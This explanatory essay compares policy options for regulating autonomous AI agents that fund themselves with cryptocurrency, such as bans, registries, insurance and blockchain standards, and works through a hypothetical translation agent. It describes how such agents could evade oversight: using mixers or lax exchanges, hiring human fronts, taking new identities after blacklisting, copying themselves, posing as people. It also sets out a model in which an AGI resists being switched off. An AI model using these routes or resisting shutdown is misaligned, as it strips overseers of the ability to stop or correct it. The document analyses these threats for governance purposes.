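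### Refusing to build them

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, objects to such agents in principle. He was answering Sigil Wen, a developer who had announced an agent that supposedly funds, improves and copies itself without human help. Wen thinks AI is now limited more by a lack of permission than by a lack of intelligence, because the internet assumes its users are people. According to *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, on the French cryptocurrency site Cryptoast, Buterin replied that putting more distance and delay between people and an AI is bad for the world. He said Ethereum was meant to free people, not to free something else while people's situation stays the same or gets worse. He also doubted that the agent is sovereign, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic control the models.

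Distance matters even if the agent means no harm. Suppose the translation agent leaves out an allergen warning in one leaflet out of forty, or about one a week. A weekly check would catch the fault after one bad leaflet, but if nobody checks, the agent could produce 52 in a year.

Buterin's remarks concern what developers ought to do. A ban would go further and penalise anyone who launched such an agent or knowingly hosted one. The usual objection is that some people will release them anyway. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, says he has met some who intend to do so as performance art, or because they believe mere computation can't be dangerous. He thinks such agents are inevitable, but that releasing them deliberately may one day be a crime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that central control and legal liability can reduce the number of agents but can't eliminate them, and that a few could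 still do a lot of damage, as early malware did.

A ban can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. Suppose it prevents nine releases out of ten. If the agents can't copy themselves, there will be a tenth as many as there would be without the ban. If they can, and their number doubles every month, the ban delays any given population size by only about 3.3 months (log₂ 10). Self-copying isn't yet common, so a ban would achieve more now than it would once agents can multiply.

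### A person behind every agent

A milder rule would let agents trade only if a named person or company is responsible for each one. That would require identity checks at the places agents can't avoid. American law already makes banks identify their customers. Guidance from the US Treasury in 2013, which Allen and colleagues describe, treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters but exempts ordinary users, so the check happens when somebody changes coins into dollars.

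Marino and Juels list several ways an agent can avoid checks at exchanges. It can use an exchange in a country that doesn't require them, choose a stablecoin whose issuer does few checks, or send its coins through a mixer such as Tornado Cash. The translation agent could pay its hosts in ether and never use an exchange.

Checks on computing would catch more agents, because every agent needs a computer to run on. Ball would protect anonymous speech on social media, but he doubts that anyone should be able to open an anonymous account with access to large-scale computing. Such checks would still miss a small agent running on a home computer.

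A registered owner may also be a front. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks, and an agent could presumably hire someone to sign a registration form. Liability makes hiring a front more expensive. If the owner of the translation agent faced a 5% chance each year of a $10,000 claim, a sensible front would demand at least $500 a year, or about 30% of the agent's surplus. Someone with no assets might accept much less, because a claimant couldn't collect anything from them.

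Registration identifies who is responsible for an agent, but it doesn't give that person a way to stop it. Lawmakers could also require the owner to keep a working off switch and test it regularly. Any agent with such a switch could be overridden, so this rule would in effect ban unstoppable agents and license the rest. It seems to be the most direct answer to Buterin's worry, and the translation agent's customers could still buy the same service from an agent with an owner.

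### An identifier and a blacklist

Ball would tie agents to a human user in many situations, but he would also allow agents that have none. Each agent would carry a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. Ownerless agents could trade if they obeyed the law, but those that committed crimes would go on a blacklist, lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen. Ball would also make it hard for ownerless agents to affect the physical world, for example by buying up the houses on his block and bulldozing them.

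His main argument against a total ban is that it would push agents towards crime, as the War on Drugs made parts of the drug trade worse. The earlier comparison of honest work and fraud shows how this could happen. If a ban raised the honest business's weekly chance of ending from 1% to 5%, its expected earnings would fall from $3,200 to $640. The $500-a-week fraud would then earn more unless its weekly risk of shutdown was above 78%. Before the ban, that threshold was about 16%.

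This shows that a ban could make a larger share of the remaining agents criminal, but not that it would produce more criminal agents. If there would be 1,000 agents without a ban, 100 of them criminal, and half of those left under a ban are criminal, the ban would still reduce the number of criminal agents as long as it left fewer than 200 agents. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a drug user can't buy the same product legally, but a shop that wants a leaflet translated can use an agent with an owner. A ban on ownerless agents would therefore create little illegal demand for translations.

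The bigger problem with Ball's proposal is that a blacklisted agent can instantly generate a new key and come back under another name. He considers attaching the identifier to the model or model family, so that crimes by some agents would count against every ownerless agent running the same model. AI systems that help design their successors would then have a reason to make them well-behaved. But anyone could damage a competitor by committing crimes with its model, and a slightly altered copy of a published model might not match the blacklist.

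If the identifier belongs to a single agent instead, a deposit could make abandoning it costly. With $1,000 on deposit, a fraud worth $500 pays only if the chance of losing the deposit is below 50%. A deposit would also give the authorities something to seize from an agent like the translator, whose ether has no issuer to freeze it.

Somebody also has to build the registry, and shops and hosts have to consult it. Ball thinks an effort led by the US government would probably fail, because he considers the government incompetent and because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He suggests that a new company or non-profit might lead it instead, with government as a partner.

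### A legal person with something to lose

A claimant needs a defendant that will still be there and can pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* discusses giving the agent a legal personality limited to that purpose. People could sue the agent, courts could fine it or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would have no human-like rights. The people behind it would also remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards, so that nobody could use the agent's legal status to avoid responsibility.

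A bond large enough to matter could amount to a ban. To post $10,000, the translation agent would have to add $9,000 to its savings, which would take 281 weeks at $32 a week. Insurance would be easier to afford. A 5% yearly chance of a $10,000 claim costs an insurer $500 a year on average. If the insurer adds 50%, the premium is $750 a year, or about $14 a week. An uninsured rival could undercut the agent by 36 cents a leaflet, so the scheme would work only if hosts or customers refused uninsured agents. The insurer could inspect the agent's work and cancel the policy, but cancelling wouldn't stop the agent from operating.

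The A-corp, the company with AI managers that Arbel and colleagues propose, would also have to name its human owners in a public record, whereas many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. A sale would take effect only after someone recorded it, as with land. Anything an AI did with the company's digital certificate would count as the company's act. The AI in charge could give its subordinates narrower permissions, such as buying things for up to $100, and the signatures would leave a trail for investigators.

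Arbel and colleagues would let an A-corp's owners keep limited liability by default. One objection is that this would shield the owners from losses greater than their investment. Suppose a $1,000 safety check would remove a 10% chance of a $50,000 loss. The check would prevent $5,000 in expected losses, but an owner with only $5,000 invested in the A-corp would save just $500 on average, less than the check costs, so she has a financial reason to skip it. If victims could also claim her other property, she would have a reason to pay for the check.

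Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that courts can already hold owners personally liable in some cases. They also argue that punishing an owner for harm she couldn't practicably have prevented doesn't deter anyone. But they overlook that an owner who can't predict an agent's next mistake can still choose not to release an agent she can't correct. Arbel and colleagues are willing to increase owners' liability if experience shows the need. The objection seems strong enough to justify higher liability from the start, at least for agents whose owners have given up the power to stop them.

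The translation agent couldn't become an A-corp unless somebody agreed to own it. A buyer would take on the risk of claims but wouldn't get the key or a way to shut the agent down.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems stronger rights: to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. They want to prevent catastrophic conflict between people and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as smart as people and can pursue long-term plans. A company that owns an AGI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AGI will have reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented payoffs, with people's payoff first in each pair.

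| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Threatening the AI with penalties adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as AI grows more capable.

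Trade can make peace worth more than a surprise attack. An AI might sell a cure for a disease in return for computing power, and courts could enforce many bargains of that size. A peace treaty is harder to enforce, because nobody would be left to do it after one side had destroyed the other. If future trade is worth 4 to each side, peace is worth 7 and a surprise attack only 5. But with these numbers, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

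The argument also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by buying some work from people and spending its own time on more valuable tasks. They accept that rights wouldn't prevent every conflict, and they regard rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AGI.

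This gives little reason to grant rights to the translation agent, which can't destroy anyone and already trades without a court. For a more capable system, the liability-shield objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because lawmakers can let an AI own property and still hold its makers liable. The makers might then pay for harm they couldn't prevent, but they could take that into account before releasing the system.

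### Limits in the systems underneath

All these rules depend on somebody who receives an order and can carry it out. Hu and Rong would rely instead on limits in the blockchain, the computing market and the hardware. They compare such a limit to the barrier in the middle of a road, which stops a car whether or not the driver knows the traffic laws.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules from constitutive ones. A regulative rule tells people how to do something they could do anyway, while a constitutive rule defines what counts as doing it. A law that fines hosts for serving unregistered agents is regulative. If a computing market's software recognises only bids that carry a valid identifier, that rule is constitutive, because an unregistered agent can't make a bid at all.

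Two draft standards for Ethereum work this way. ERC-8004 sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and checked work. ERC-8183 holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms the job, and extra code can block agents whose reputation is too low. For example, a shop could deposit $5 to have a leaflet translated, and the agent would receive the money only if the evaluator approved the translation.

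Hu and Rong present ERC-8183 as a response to the incapacitation gap, but it controls payments and can't halt an agent. If every evaluator rejected the translation agent, it could still run for almost six weeks on its savings while looking for customers elsewhere. Reputations may also be easy to fake, because an agent could give itself good reviews by trading among linked addresses, as many x402 users already seem to do.

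A computing market might, for example, refuse agents that score below 80 out of 100. Whoever writes such limits has power over everyone who uses the system, and Hu and Rong set four conditions for using that power fairly.

- Legitimacy: somebody must have had the authority to set the limit. Elected bodies authorise building codes, but no such body stands behind a global protocol, and votes by token holders favour the rich.
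- Contestability: people must be able to challenge the limit and change it, for instance through an upgrade procedure or an expiry date.
- Transparency: the designers must explain in plain language what the limit does and what it sacrifices, as well as publishing the code.
- Non-domination: nobody should be able to use the limit arbitrarily, as a large operator might by raising it to 95 to shut out smaller rivals.

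Contestability and non-domination can conflict. If the limit is easy to change, whoever controls the changes gains power, but if nobody can change it, a mistake may last for years. Requiring a delay before each change and approval from several independent groups would help with both. Hu and Rong acknowledge that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

Hu and Rong also name two likely failures. Designers may gain too much power, and agents may move to more permissive blockchains, as Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. Hu and Rong think these problems are still easier to deal with than anonymous agents, because fewer people build the underlying systems and the authorities can find them. Their approach therefore still depends on ordinary law, applied to standards bodies, chip makers and the people who maintain blockchain software.

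Some of the technical work that Marino and Juels call for would supply parts for such a system. They want researchers to develop spending limits for agents, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, reversible transactions, and kill switches for contracts. They also want developers to test, before releasing an agent, whether it tends to create scams or hide payments. The tests should include agents without wallets, since an agent might learn to set one up.

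They suggest that exchanges and wallet companies watch for patterns typical of agents, and that payment platforms ask for human approval when a transaction looks unusual. To avoid annoying other blockchain users, they would apply the new restrictions only to agents. That will be hard if, as they also argue, nobody can reliably tell an agent's transactions from a person's. Controls that the developer has to install also won't help if the developer wants the agent to be unstoppable.

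### What companies and governments have adopted

Large companies have mostly refused access to outside agents. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 and that Amazon blocked it two weeks later. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replied that the user approves every transaction, but Amazon can't verify that. JPMorgan Chase prohibits outside agents from accessing customers' accounts.

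Proof, an identity-verification company in Boston, has introduced a protocol called x401 to address this problem. According to Daodu, websites can use it to demand evidence of whom an agent represents, checked against a government ID and a biometric signature, before they approve a transaction. An agent with no principal couldn't pass this check. If many shops adopted x401 alone, they would require a person behind every agent. Ball's scheme would need a second kind of credential for ownerless agents, and shops willing to accept it. If shops block agents that identify themselves honestly, developers have a reason to make their agents pose as people.

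Existing government rules mostly apply to the people and companies around the agent. A 2025 California law requires certain developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Arbel and colleagues note that these risks include a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models, but Hu and Rong point out that the exemptions assume an identifiable provider and don't address pseudonymous developers or agents that pay for themselves. In May 2026, Hu and Rong described ERC-8004 and ERC-8183 as drafts that few people used.

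### Deciding about the translation agent

The table compares the rules on the four questions.

| Rule | What it requires | Whom it can reach | How it fails | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the agents | Penalties for launching or hosting them | Known developers and hosts | People release agents anonymously | Buterin opposes such agents, though his remarks don't set out a law |
| Require a responsible person | Identity checks on money and computing | Agents that use services with checks | Fronts register, or owners can't stop their agents | Ball, for many uses |
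| Identify and blacklist | A registry that shops and hosts consult | Agents that want lawful trade | Offenders take a new identifier | Ball |
| Limited legal personality | Assets that a court can reach | Insured or bonded agents, and A-corp owners | Losses exceed the fund and makers escape | Arbel and colleagues, and Salib and Goldstein for AGI |
| Limits in infrastructure | Shared standards and operators who apply them | Agents on those systems | Agents move, or designers abuse their power | Hu and Rong |

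Suppose a regulator finds the translation agent and must decide what to do with it. A ban would require all four hosts to refuse it. The shops would lose a cheap translator they could easily replace, and the $1,000 might stay locked behind the sealed key. A rule that requires a responsible person would probably lead to the same result more slowly, because neither the agent's launcher nor a stranger has much reason to come forward and accept liability for it.

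Under Ball's scheme, the agent could register and keep operating. A $1,000 deposit would take all its savings, so a bad week could then put it out of business. Insurance at $14 a week would leave it a surplus and give an injured customer up to $10,000. Payment through ERC-8183 would protect a shop's $5 but wouldn't cover the cost of recalling a product whose leaflet lacked an allergen warning.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If harmful translations occur at random, a year without one is still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average of three a year. Some shops may also have found a mistake but had nobody to complain to.

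The regulator also has to consider whether it could stop the agent later. Today, the four hosts can shut it down by acting together. If it spreads to forty hosts in a dozen countries, they may never manage that, and evidence of harm could then come too late for anyone to act on it. A reasonable decision would let the agent continue if it registers, carries insurance and stays with hosts that have agreed in advance to cut it off together. The hosts should refuse to sell it computing power to run copies of itself. If it won't accept these conditions, or no insurer will cover it, the hosts should stop serving it while there are only four of them.
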